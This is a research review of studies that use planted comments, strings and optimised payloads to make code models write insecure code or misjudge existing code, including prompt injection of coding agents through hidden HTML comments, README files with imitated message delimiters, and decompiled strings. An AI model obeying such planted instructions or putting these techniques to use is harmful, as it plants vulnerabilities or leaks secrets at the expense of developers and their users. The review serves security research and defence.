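The intervals for DeepSeek and Qwen lie within the ten-point margin. Granite's interval runs from 5.3 to 11.0, so the two Granite models don't pass the test, and tuning seems to have helped a little in that pair. The prompt format also differed within each pair, because tuned models received the request in their usual chat format while base models received it as plain text under headings. Even so, a tuned model that wrote vulnerable code in 84% of these tasks was not much safer in practice.

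### How much of the effect comes from the comment?

Most of the ordinary exercises gave a model little chance to write a vulnerability, but it might have written insecure web handlers fairly often even with neutral comments. Some of the requested features are also hard to build safely. For example, a handler that runs whatever program a web user names is dangerous by design, and a secure version would have to restrict the choice of program or refuse the request.

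Another problem is that the model was prompted to complete the parts marked by the comment. The experiment therefore shows that models will carry out an insecure specification, but not that a planted comment can override or extend what the user wanted. In a real attack, the developer might ask only for help with a different function in the same file.

To isolate the comment's effect, researchers would prepare two versions of each handler that differ only in the comment. In one comment, they would ask for the insecure method, and in the other, they would ask for the same feature without saying how to build it. The feature could be built either securely or insecurely, and the rest of the code would contain no weakness. The model would receive the same ordinary request each time, with no mention of comments, and the detector would check only for the weakness the attacker wanted.

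If *b* of the *n* tasks came out insecure only with the attacker's comment, and *c* only with the neutral one, then

effect of the comment = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Suppose that 300 of 700 handlers were insecure with both comments, 250 only with the attacker's and 10 only with the neutral one. The rate with the attacker's comment would be 79%, close to the published figures, but that would be 34 percentage points higher than with the neutral comment. These numbers are invented, and the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

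Munir and colleagues describe this design and give two reasons for not using it. They had written the ordinary tasks separately, so no matching versions existed. Their detectors also check the whole program, so they would flag both versions of a handler whose surrounding code was already insecure. This would understate the comment's effect. The same flaw could inflate the published rates, since a handler might count as vulnerable because of code the model didn't write.

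The closest thing to a paired test comes from *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, which changed the comments and kept the tasks the same. In one of its attacks, GPT-4o reversed any security advice in the comments, so that a reminder to validate input became an instruction not to. The targets were three methods that are supposed to make models write safer code:

- SVEN adds a learned prefix to the model's input to steer it towards secure code. With reversed comments, the share of secure completions fell by 13.1 percentage points, from 93.7%.
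- SafeCoder trains the model further on examples of secure code. Its share of secure completions fell from 89.0% to 80.6%.
- PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt. Its share of secure code rose from 88% to 95%, possibly because the confusing comments triggered extra rounds of repair.

These effects are far smaller than the 74 to 88 point gaps Munir and colleagues found. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because these models had protection and reversed advice is less explicit than a comment that describes the insecure code.

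SVEN can also steer a model towards insecure code. When it was used this way, the same reversed comments raised the share of secure completions from 35.2% to 46.3%. The comments may have weakened the influence of SVEN's prefix in both directions, because simply pushing models towards insecure code should have lowered this share.

### Open instructions and subtle hints

Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, compared open and subtle requests for insecure code in 2,800 trials with four models. Some prompts contained a comment that openly requested an insecure method. Others only hinted at one, for example by calling the code a quick prototype that could skip validation. A third group included a piece of vulnerable code as a reference. The table shows how often each kind of prompt led to vulnerable code:

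| Model | Neutral prompt | Open instruction | Subtle hint | Vulnerable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12% | 20% | 0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 100% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

On average, open instructions worked 55% of the time and subtle hints 17.5%. This limits an attacker, because the comments that work best are also the easiest for a reviewer to recognise. Different wording may reduce the problem. Phrases that justify an insecure method by the need to support older software would look normal in many projects, and Del Orbe and colleagues report that they succeeded 51.7% of the time. Phrases such as "must use" did slightly better, at 58.3%.

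The study's main result is a 10.7-fold rise in vulnerable output, from 3.5% with neutral prompts to 37.4% with adversarial ones. Both percentages are simple averages of the four models' rates, although the two open models had 1,000 trials each and GPT-4 had only 300. Weighting the models by number of trials gives a rise from 5.0% to 31.2%, or about sixfold.

The published tables are also inconsistent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall rate under attack is 68.7%, but averaging its three kinds of attack gives 71.7%, and averaging its five types of weakness gives 49.6%. These numbers should match because the trials were divided equally. The large difference between open instructions and subtle hints for the GPT models is probably real despite such errors, but small differences in the table are not reliable.

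Results for CodeLlama appear to depend heavily on the set-up. With open instructions, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote vulnerable code in 20% of Del Orbe and colleagues' trials, while the 13-billion-parameter version did so in 77.6% of Munir and colleagues' tasks. Model size is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Del Orbe and colleagues counted code as vulnerable only if a majority of their three static analysis tools agreed, and two of those tools each handle only one of the study's two languages. Munir and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable if any of five detectors flagged it. The two studies also used different tasks and prompts.

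The two GPT models wrote no vulnerable code in response to neutral prompts but were the most likely to obey an explicit instruction to write insecure code. Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them more likely to obey such requests. Their study can't test this, because the GPT models also differ from the open models in size and training data. In Munir and colleagues' matched pairs of models, instruction tuning slightly reduced the rate of vulnerable code.

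### Why handwritten text did worse in ShadowCode's tests

ShadowCode's optimised payloads succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for handwritten text. A length limit is part of the reason, but the handwritten text could be up to 29 tokens long, more than twice the length of the optimised payloads. The definition of success probably matters more, because Yang and colleagues required the target code at the chosen position, whereas Munir and colleagues would also have counted a different weakness elsewhere in the completion.

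Some of ShadowCode's targets, such as a command that deletes files, had nothing to do with the surrounding program. Munir and colleagues' comments described the function the model was writing, so following them produced a sensible program. Their prompt also told the model to act on the comments, whereas ShadowCode's task was ordinary code completion.

CodeGeeX2-6b wrote the target code less often with the handwritten text (11.2% of cases) than without any payload (15.0%). On one set of Java tasks, the rate dropped from 24.0% to 0.9%. The text may have steered the model away from code it would otherwise have written.

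INSEC allows a fairer comparison because Jenko and colleagues judged prepared and optimised comments by the same rule. On StarCoder-3B, the prepared comments reached a vulnerability rate of 50% without search, and search raised it considerably. The prepared wording alone therefore produced a good part of the effect.

A comment's content seems to matter more than whether it is labelled TODO. The INSEC starting text that least often led to a final payload was a TODO note saying only that there was a vulnerability to fix. Munir and colleagues also used TODO comments, but theirs described the code to write.

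An optimisation search may add little for an attacker who can write a full sentence and would accept any serious weakness. It helps more when the attacker wants particular code at a particular place and has room for only a few tokens.

### Insecure code and wrong code

An attacker who wants to plant a vulnerability needs code that works, because a developer would probably reject or repair anything else. Measuring vulnerability doesn't show whether code works, since a working program can be insecure and one that crashes at once may contain no weakness that a detector can find. Munir and colleagues say they checked that every completion carried out the requested task, and they ran some of them. Del Orbe and colleagues measured only vulnerability.

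Other researchers have measured only correctness. In a bachelor's thesis from Brno University of Technology, *The Impact of Adversarial In-Context Examples on Code Generation Models*, Mazurava (2026) added short misleading Python comments to programming tasks and kept the task, the model and the tests the same. The security studies lack this paired design. The comments reduced the correctness of code from several open models, including CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. The effect was clearest when the model wrote a single function. It was less consistent for whole classes, but comments about how a class's functions should work together still reduced correctness.

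Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, changed code, task descriptions and comments, and checked whether the models' programs still worked. They grouped the changes by size, from single characters to whole sentences. Changes to words did serious harm, while changes to whole sentences generally did the least. Models may ignore an irrelevant sentence more easily than they detect a wrong word in a relevant one. If so, a comment that looks like part of the specification would be more dangerous than an obvious addition. But the study measured whether programs worked, and a comment that breaks a program doesn't necessarily make it insecure.

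*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* measured both properties on a further set of Python tasks that came with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Each cell in the table gives the share of expected outputs with the original comments, followed by the share after GPT-4o had reversed the security advice:

| Method | Flagged as insecure by CodeQL | Did not work | Worked and was secure, according to unit tests |
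|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 13.1%, then 1.9% | 46.0%, then 38.4% | 5.8%, then 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 8.7%, then 6.0% | 37.0%, then 41.2% | 3.0%, then 2.8% |
| PromSec | 1.5%, then 0.6% | 60.0%, then 70.8% | 13.3%, then 3.1% |

The unit tests show that the attack left all three methods producing less code that was both secure and working, even though CodeQL alone rated them safer. SVEN looked safer partly because it more often produced no output, and a missing program can't trigger a warning. The paper also gives a stricter combined score, which requires code to pass the unit tests and satisfy every detector. This score should never be higher than the unit-test score, but it is for all three methods, so the unit-test figures are safer to use.

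Detectors can also disagree about working code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a function, written by a model using SVEN, that unpacks web request data in a way that lets an attacker run arbitrary code. CodeQL reported no vulnerability, while GPT-4o and the Python checker Bandit both flagged it. Tessa and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which 71.91% of SVEN's output counted as secure, but only 29.14% was both secure and correct. A study of planted comments would need to measure the share of code that both passes its functional tests and contains the weakness the attacker wanted. None of the studies of plain comments reports this figure.

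### Leading models of 2026

No published study appears to have measured how often a plain comment makes the leading closed models of 2026 write insecure code. Munir and colleagues excluded closed models so that others could reproduce their results exactly, and Del Orbe and colleagues used models available in December 2024. Two studies of coding agents provide indirect evidence about newer systems.

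Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected 43 attacks from GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Attackers had hidden instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent can read. Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model followed eight, and the other four followed none.

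This is encouraging, but the attacks weren't requests for insecure code. In one, the attacker told an agent to copy a secret access token to a place where it could leak. A model may recognise such an instruction as suspicious more easily than a comment that recommends an outdated encryption method. The attackers also may not have tested their text on these models.

The other study shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on the user's request, which was the same in all of Munir and colleagues' trials. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repositories containing malicious scripts that tried to send out a secret. With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. The request to run tests also led to the highest success rate with GPT-5.5 and Claude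 Sonnet 4.6.

The scripts in this study were live code, so the rates are weak evidence about comments. But a comment's influence could depend on the request too. A planted TODO is much more likely to work when a developer asks an agent to finish every TODO in a project than when they ask it to correct a single line. Zhu and colleagues also found that explicit security rules made the agent warn users more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the script had already run before the warning came. An early warning might be more useful against an insecure suggestion, which does no harm until somebody accepts and runs it.

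## Does it matter where the payload sits and how long it is?

An optimised payload seems to work best as a short comment just above the code the model is about to write. It can also work in a string, elsewhere in the file or in another file, though often less well. Most of the evidence comes from side experiments in the attack studies, usually on only one or two models.

### Comments, strings and dead code

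ShadowCode, the attack that computes payloads from a model's weights, normally puts them in comments. Yang and colleagues also tried them in a string assigned to a variable and in text that the program prints:

| Language | Comment | Assigned string | Printed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 97.9% | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| Java | 84.2% | 78.6% | 66.5% |
| C/C++ | 75.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

The paper gives the success rates for assigned strings and printed text, and how far each fell below the rate for comments. The figures in the comment column are the rates for assigned strings plus that drop.

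The two losses reported for Java are inconsistent. A loss of 5.6 percentage points for assigned strings implies a comment rate of 84.2%, but a loss of 9.0 points for printed text implies 75.5%. The lower figure is the comment rate for C/C++, so the researchers probably used it by mistake. If so, the loss for printed text in Java would be 17.7 points, the largest of the six.

The Python losses may also be wrong. The comment rates for Java and C/C++ match CodeGemma-2b's results on the translated HumanEval exercises, but the Python rate of 97.9% is the result for the larger CodeGemma-7b. CodeGemma-2b reached 93.4% in Python. If the researchers ran all the string tests on CodeGemma-2b, the Python losses were only 3.3 and 10.4 points.

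Even with these corrections, comments did best and printed text did worst in all three languages. The lowest rate was 65.0%, in C/C++, far above the 1.9% that CodeGemma-2b reached in that language without a payload. Another drawback of printed text for an attacker is that anyone who runs the program may see it.

Jenko and colleagues tested whether the comment symbol matters in INSEC, their query-based attack. Payloads formatted as comments gave a vulnerability rate 6% higher and correctness 11% higher than the same kind of text without a comment symbol. Bare text in the middle of a program can change its meaning or stop it from compiling, which probably explains much of the loss in correctness. The bare text was also on the same line as the completion, while the comment was on the line above, so the comparison changed both format and position.

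Dead code is harder to place in this ranking. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* used comments and dead code to attack PromSec, a method for repairing insecure programs. The researchers added dead code at the end of the file, inside several functions, or at sensitive points chosen with the earlier DIP attack. The comments gave security advice and the dead code was only clutter, so any difference in their effects could come from their content.

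*Think Before You Code* (2026) explicitly told models to write the same harmful keyword in a comment, a string or a local variable. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini usually reproduced it in all three cases. The experiment varied where the keyword appeared in the models' answers, so it did not test whether a payload's position in their context matters.

No study appears to have compared the same payload in a comment, a string and dead code on one current model. Such a test would also need a payload optimised separately for each region, because one optimised in a comment might do worse in a string only because the search never tried it there.

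### Position within the file

Jenko and colleagues tried INSEC's payload in seven places on StarCoder-3B: the start of the file, the line above the completion, the start of the completion's own line, just before the completion, just after it, the line below, and the end of the file. Placing it on the line above the completion gave the best compromise between making the code insecure and keeping it working.

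This fits the usual habit of putting a comment above the code it describes. In Python, a comment also runs to the end of the line, so a payload comment on the same line as the completion could turn the completion into a comment too.

The files in these tests were short, averaging 9 to 34 lines depending on the type of weakness, and the longest had 75 lines. Even a comment at the start of a file was therefore fairly close to the completion. The results don't show how quickly the effect would fade in a file with thousands of lines.

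Munir and colleagues, who used plain comments that openly described insecure code, found that position made little difference. They took 30 unfinished web handlers and put the same comment before the imports, at the point where code was missing, or after the function. Two instruction-tuned models then completed each version:

| Position of the comment | Vulnerable completions, DeepSeek-Coder | Vulnerable completions, Qwen2.5 |
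|---|---|---|
| Top of the file | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Where code is missing | 26 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Bottom of the file | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

They concluded that the comment works wherever it appears. With only 30 handlers, though, the 95% confidence intervals are 24 to 31 percentage points wide, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The averages also hide changes in individual handlers. The researchers report Cochran's Q, a statistic for comparing yes-or-no results when the same tasks go through several conditions. For three positions,

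*Q* = [3(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) − (*a* + *b* + *c*)²] / *m*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of vulnerable completions at each position, and *m* is the number of handlers with different outcomes at different positions. For DeepSeek-Coder, the top of the fraction is 6 and the published *Q* is 0.75, so *m* must be 8. For Qwen2.5, the same calculation gives 8 / 1.60 = 5.

Moving the comment therefore changed the outcome for 8 of the 30 handlers with one model and 5 with the other, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Random sampling can't explain them, because the models always chose the most probable next token. An attacker who knows the victim's file might benefit from choosing the position carefully, even if no position is best in general.

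Position probably mattered less here than in ordinary use, because the prompt directed the models to the comment. No instruction directed the model to INSEC's payload, and the payload was much shorter than a sentence describing the code to write, so being next to the completion may have mattered more.

### Payloads in other files

A payload can work from a file other than the one the developer is editing. ShadowCode showed this by attacking Copilot through a helper file. The payload included part of the helper function's name, which may have helped the model connect the comment with the developer's call to the function. This is one successful case, and Yang and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for payloads in other files.

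A payload in another file can fail because the assistant never reads that file, or because the model reads the payload and ignores it. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured these separately. They planted an instruction to run a script in real repositories, then asked a coding agent to explain what the code did and how it was organised. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They write the success rate as

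success rate = *R* × *C*

where *R* is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file with the payload, and *C* is the share of those sessions in which it then ran the script.

The attack succeeded in 38% of sessions when the payload was in a source file two directory levels below the top of the repository, 24% at three levels and 8.5% at four. The agent opened the file in 86% of sessions at the second level but less often further down. Once it had opened the file, it obeyed the payload about 40% of the time at the first three levels and less often at the fourth, so most of the early drop came from the agent not opening the file.

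The attack's success also varied with how modular the repository was. When the payload was at the start of the main README file, the attack succeeded in 44.0% of sessions in the least modular repositories and 26.5% in the most modular ones. The agent nearly always read the README, so the difference came mainly from how often it obeyed the payload. This is only a correlation, since modular repositories may also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their documentation.

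Day and colleagues also moved the payload within the README, and the best position for an attack depended on how they presented the payload. An agent that had read a plain payload obeyed it 8% of the time when it was at the beginning of the file, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. The researchers think that by the end, the model has read enough to treat the instruction as part of the documentation. When they surrounded the payload with imitations of the markers that separate messages in the model's input, the agent obeyed 6% of the time at the beginning, 7% in the middle and 20% at the end.

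These rates are useful mainly for comparisons within each experiment. In another test with a payload in the README, the overall success rate was about 26%, far higher than any rate for the plain payload in the position test. The user's request also encouraged the agent to open many files, which a request to fix one function might not do. Running a script is also a different goal from writing insecure code, and there is still no comparable measurement of how often a comment in one file makes a model write a vulnerability in another.

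### How many tokens does a payload need?

INSEC works with very short payloads. On StarCoder-3B, a single token had too little effect, but five tokens worked well, and longer payloads of up to 40 tokens did no better. At 80 tokens, both the vulnerability rate and correctness began to fall. Jenko and colleagues therefore used five tokens in almost all their main tests. The exceptions were six types of weakness on Copilot, where they used ten tokens for five types and 15 for the other.

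The weaker result at 80 tokens may be partly due to the search method. At each step, INSEC replaces a random number of tokens, from one to the whole payload. The average is three replacements in a five-token payload and about 40 in an 80-token one. Replacing 40 tokens at once would usually damage the useful parts of a promising payload. A search that changed fewer tokens at a time might find better long payloads.

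The loss of correctness is easier to attribute to length. INSEC's combined payloads show the same pattern. Correctness is still high with four payloads (about 20 tokens) but lower with 16 (about 80 tokens). On tasks unrelated to security, a longer insertion gives the model more irrelevant text to process.

ShadowCode benefited more from extra length. Yang and colleagues tested payloads of 0 to 20 tokens in steps of two, and the success rate rose throughout, apart from small fluctuations near 100%. Very short payloads could reach 60%, but above 80% each further gain took more tokens.

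The different goals may explain why ShadowCode needs more tokens. INSEC only has to make one type of weakness more likely, while ShadowCode has to specify a position and the exact code to write there. ShadowCode's search also changes one token at a time, which makes longer payloads easier to improve. ShadowCode's tests stopped at 20 tokens and didn't measure whether the model's other suggestions still worked, so they could not have found the decline that INSEC showed at 80 tokens.

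An attacker has to balance the payload's effect against its visibility and the quality of the model's other suggestions, and the right balance depends on how the payload reaches the model. Adding tokens to INSEC's hidden payload makes it little more visible, but because the payload is in every request, even a small loss of correctness could make the whole tool seem worse. A comment in a shared repository affects only requests that include it, so the correctness of other suggestions matters less, but any reviewer who opens the file can see it. Extra tokens make the comment easier to notice, unless they turn a strange fragment into a normal-looking sentence.

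No study appears to have varied the length of a plain comment while keeping its meaning the same, so it is unclear how much of a readable instruction an attacker could cut before it stopped working.

### What survives compilation?

Compilers discard comments, so a comment can influence a model only if the model reads the source code. Compilers for languages such as C usually also discard strings that the program never uses, but strings it uses normally remain in the compiled file, where other software can extract them.

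The payload's location matters when analysts examine a program without its source code, as they often do with suspected malware. They use a decompiler, which turns machine code into something similar to the original source. The decompiled code lacks the original comments but can still include strings. If an analyst gives that code to a language model, a payload in one of those strings becomes part of the model's context.

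Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, showed that such strings can mislead a model about what a program does. They tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b on four small C programs, using the decompiler Ghidra. In every case, the model described a program other than the one it was analysing. They prepared the payloads using only Qwen3-8B, yet the payloads also worked on the larger gpt-oss-120b, which found some text from the real programs but in one case explained it as left over from older code.

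These payloads were far longer than ShadowCode's or INSEC's. The decompiler, Ghidra, cuts off strings after 2,048 characters, and the attack failed when part of the payload was missing. Crawford and colleagues got around this in larger programs by putting a separate payload in each function. They acknowledge that a human analyst would easily notice such a long, unnecessary string, so the attack mainly threatens analysis that nobody checks. They did not test it on real malware or on leading commercial models.

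## Do misleading comments change how models judge existing code?

Misleading comments can change a model's conclusions about existing code, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the task. In a test of security review, comments that falsely described insecure code as safe made little overall difference. When models had to predict what a program returns, false comments lowered their accuracy by almost a quarter.

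### A test with identical code and different comments

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. Static analysis tools confirmed that every flaw was detectable. Thornton then prepared versions of each program that differed only in their comments:

- no comments
- accurate comments, including warnings about the vulnerability
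- neutral comments that didn't mention security
- misleading comments that described the code wrongly, for example by calling an unsafe database query safe
- adversarial comments, which claimed that a security team had approved the code or that another system checked the input

The first 30 programs also had three more elaborate versions. One included fake records of a security review, another buried a brief reassurance among long comments on harmless code, and the third cited real security standards in a false argument.

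The imagined attacker is an insider or outside contributor who can change only the comments and doesn't know which model will review them. The comments also had to look plausible to a human reviewer, so none openly told the model to ignore its instructions.

Thornton ran five commercial models on all the versions, with three prompts. Three open models reviewed only the uncommented and adversarial versions, with the plainest prompt. This came to 9,366 evaluations, 417 of which failed, mostly because of errors in Perplexity's service. The table shows the results for the plainest prompt. "Lost" flaws are those a model found only without the adversarial comments, and "gained" flaws are those it found only with them.

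| Model | Found without comments | Found with adversarial comments | Lost | Gained | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
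| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

Detection changed by at most five percentage points in either direction, and no change was statistically significant.

### What the paired test can detect

DeepSeek Chat gave the same verdict on 94 of the 100 programs with and without the adversarial comments. Of the other six, it lost one flaw and gained five. If the comments had no effect, each of these six changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, is

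*p* = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 0.219

Of the 64 possible outcomes for the six changes, one has all six going in a given direction and six have all but one doing so. Counting both directions gives 14 outcomes, so chance alone would produce a result like this about 22% of the time, far above the usual 5% threshold. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which uses only the pairs with different verdicts.

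With so few changed verdicts, the test can miss a real effect. If adversarial comments made a model miss five flaws it would otherwise catch, and catch no new ones, *p* would be 0.0625, which is not significant. Yet Thornton treats a five-point drop as the smallest that matters in practice. The open models changed their verdicts more often, so a drop would have had to be larger to be significant. For Llama, with 23 changed verdicts, the smallest significant split would have been 17 to 6, a net loss of 11 points.

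The combined counts across all eight models are more informative. In 773 comparisons, the comments made models miss 48 flaws they otherwise caught and catch 53 they otherwise missed, a net gain of 0.6 percentage points in detection. The comparisons aren't independent, because every model saw the same programs, but a general drop of five points looks unlikely. A moderate effect on one model remains possible.

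The three open models each changed their verdicts on 22 to 29 programs, even though the average effect was near zero. Either the comments influenced individual verdicts in both directions, or the models' answers vary from one run to the next. Thornton ran each combination only once, arguing that leading models give nearly the same verdict every time at the low temperature used. Running the uncommented programs twice would have shown how much the verdicts vary without any change in the comments.

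The difference matters to an attacker, who may need only one flaw to go undetected. Three of the five commercial models missed the flaw in a Java program with a multi-step permission check when the program contained adversarial comments. If such misses are repeatable, an attacker could look for programs where false comments work, even though they fail on most programs.

Truthful comments made little difference either. Even when a comment warned about the vulnerability, the commercial models found 92% to 96% of the flaws, compared with 89% to 96% without comments. The misleading comments, which described the code wrongly, lowered detection in all five commercial models by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points. Describing code wrongly might therefore lower detection slightly more than falsely claiming it was approved, but the paper gives no paired counts for the misleading comments.

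### Why elaborate comments seemed to improve detection

The models' detection rates with and without elaborate comments are not directly comparable, because only the first 30 of the 100 programs had these comments. DeepSeek Chat found 100% of the flaws when reassurance was buried among long comments, and 89% in the 100 uncommented programs. On the first 30 programs alone, it found all 30 flaws with the comments and 29 without any, so the apparent gain of 11 points comes down to one extra flaw.

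Thornton chose the 30 programs by their order in the collection. Of these, 21 were in Python and nine in JavaScript, with none in Java, where detection was lowest. Without comments, the commercial models found an average of 98.0% of the flaws in this subset and 90.5% in the other 70 programs. Three of the models had found all 30 flaws, so the elaborate comments could not have raised their scores.

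This explanation makes sense, but the paper's figures don't fully support it. An average of 98.0% across five models means three misses in total. But a separate list of difficult programs includes three from the first 30, and the commercial models missed those three a total of ten times when the code had no comments. The list also gives one of the three as Java, although the subset supposedly has no Java programs. If the list is right, the subset's average was at most 93.3%, about the same as for the full collection, so the subset wasn't easier.

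### How the scoring and samples limit the result

The scoring could hide some successful attacks. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the model's answer contained any keyword for that type of vulnerability. Adversarial comments often name the flaw to deny it, so an answer that repeated the denial and approved the code could count as a detection. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because both versions of a program are scored with the same keywords, but this one can't, because it only happens when there is a comment to repeat.

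In a manual check, one of 14 answers to the elaborate comments contained an error of this kind. The sample is too small to show how common the error is, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 20.7%. The results for accurate comments are some evidence that models didn't often repeat comments. The accurate comments also named the flaw, so frequent repetition should have made nearly every program with them count as a detection, which didn't happen.

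Thornton didn't measure false alarms, so a model that flags all code as vulnerable would get a perfect score regardless of the comments and appear very robust.

The programs are also simpler than most real code. Thornton wrote all of them, typically in 15 to 60 lines, with one flaw in a single file. In a large project, a reviewer may not be able to tell from one file whether another system checks the input, so a comment falsely claiming that it does could be more persuasive.

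The study used the same comments throughout, but a real attacker with access to the same reviewer could try many comments and keep the ones that worked. The results therefore don't show whether these models would withstand an attacker who adapts.

### Predicting what a program returns

False comments did much more damage in a different task. Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, gave 17 models a Python function and an input and asked what the function would return. The 1,279 questions covered short functions written by a model and human solutions to programming exercises. The researchers altered the functions in four ways, and ran each one to check that it still returned the correct value:

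- Structural changes removed meaningful names, made conditions more roundabout and added dead code.
- Misleading comments contradicted the code, for example by saying that a loop had no effect on the result.
- Misleading print statements made similar false claims in text that the program displays. *TREAT* (2025), a later set of tests that reuses CodeCrash, describes these as a check on whether the effect depends on the format.
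- Misleading hints were comments that gave a plausible but wrong return value.

The average drops in accuracy, relative to the unaltered functions, were:

| Change | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Structural changes | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Misleading comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Misleading print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Misleading hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |

The paper's main result is an average relative drop of 23.2%, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 38.4%. Structural changes make up half of this weighted average. Without them, the remaining weights give a similar drop of 21.8% for misleading text alone.

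Adding dead code alone lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for misleading comments. The comments probably did more harm because, besides adding clutter, they pointed towards a wrong answer.

Two examples show how a comment can override correct reasoning. Lam and colleagues report that GPT-4o worked through a function correctly, then gave an answer that matched the false comments without mentioning them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated a result of 4 but answered 3, the number in a misleading hint.

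Telling models to ignore comments helped only a little when they answered directly. On the programming exercises, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 39.7% with misleading comments, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, still ten points below the result on clean code.

The effect largely disappeared when the researchers instead asked models for an input that would produce a given output. In this task, misleading comments raised accuracy by 4.2% on average. Several inputs can be correct, and comments that dismissed parts of the code seem to have led models to simple inputs that avoided those parts. Misleading hints still lowered accuracy by 20.0%, so the harm depends on both the task and the content of the comment.

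### Reasoning collapse

Lam and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering. These models got more than 93% of the unaltered questions right, and most lost little accuracy with misleading comments. Misleading hints caused more problems than misleading comments. On the programming exercises, the hints lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 points at its high one. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B stayed accurate but used roughly two to three times as many tokens.

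A wrong hint can make a model check its own work repeatedly, in extreme cases without ever reaching an answer. The researchers call this reasoning collapse. In one exercise, QwQ-32B correctly calculated a return value of −1 and confirmed it, but then considered a comment that gave the value as 12. It repeated the calculation several times, searched for combinations of numbers that added up to 12, and finally wrote "Hmm" thousands of times until the software stopped it.

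Lam and colleagues suggest in their slides that the model was trying to justify the hint while keeping to its own calculation, and could not reconcile the two. This describes the model's output, but doesn't establish what inside the model caused the loop.

Such extreme cases occurred in four of the 479 exercises, and only with QwQ-32B, a model from March 2025. Misleading hints lowered its overall accuracy by only about one point. An attacker could use this weakness to waste a reviewer's time and computing budget, but these results provide no evidence that it would help get a vulnerability approved.

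### Is writing code easier to influence than checking it?

Thornton concludes that comments influence what models write much more than what they detect, and contrasts the small changes in detection with success rates of 75% to 100% in attacks on code writing. But the 100% figure comes from a study by Keuper (2025) in which hidden instructions influenced model-written reviews of scientific papers rather than code writing. Reviewing papers is a judging task, so this result shows that models can be easy to influence when they assess existing work.

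The lower figure comes from HACKODE. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) reports that this attack needs an average of 179 rounds of search to compute its text. Thornton's comments were not optimised, and the two studies also used different models and tasks. Sun and colleagues found that optimised payloads weakened detection, whereas Thornton's fixed comments did not. The gap between HACKODE and Thornton's results could therefore come largely from the attackers' methods.

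Munir and colleagues found that plain comments also worked well when models were writing code. But their comments fitted the task of completing the code, while Thornton asked models to find flaws that the comments denied. A comment that fits the user's request may have more influence than one that opposes it, whether the model is writing code or checking it.

A closer comparison gives a smaller gap. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, reversed security advice lowered the share of secure completions by 13.1 percentage points for SVEN and 8.4 for SafeCoder. These drops are larger than any in Thornton's study but far smaller than 75 points. Both models have added protection, so the drops may understate the effect on ordinary models.

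There is still good reason to expect false comments to mislead models less when they check code than when they write it, but having the code available doesn't reliably protect them. Before a model writes a function, a comment may be the best available evidence of what the function should do. When the model checks finished code, it can compare the comment with the code. Thornton also argues that security review is harder to manipulate because the answer is verifiable. But the return values in *CodeCrash* are verifiable too, and false comments mislead models about them even though the values depend only on code that the model can read.

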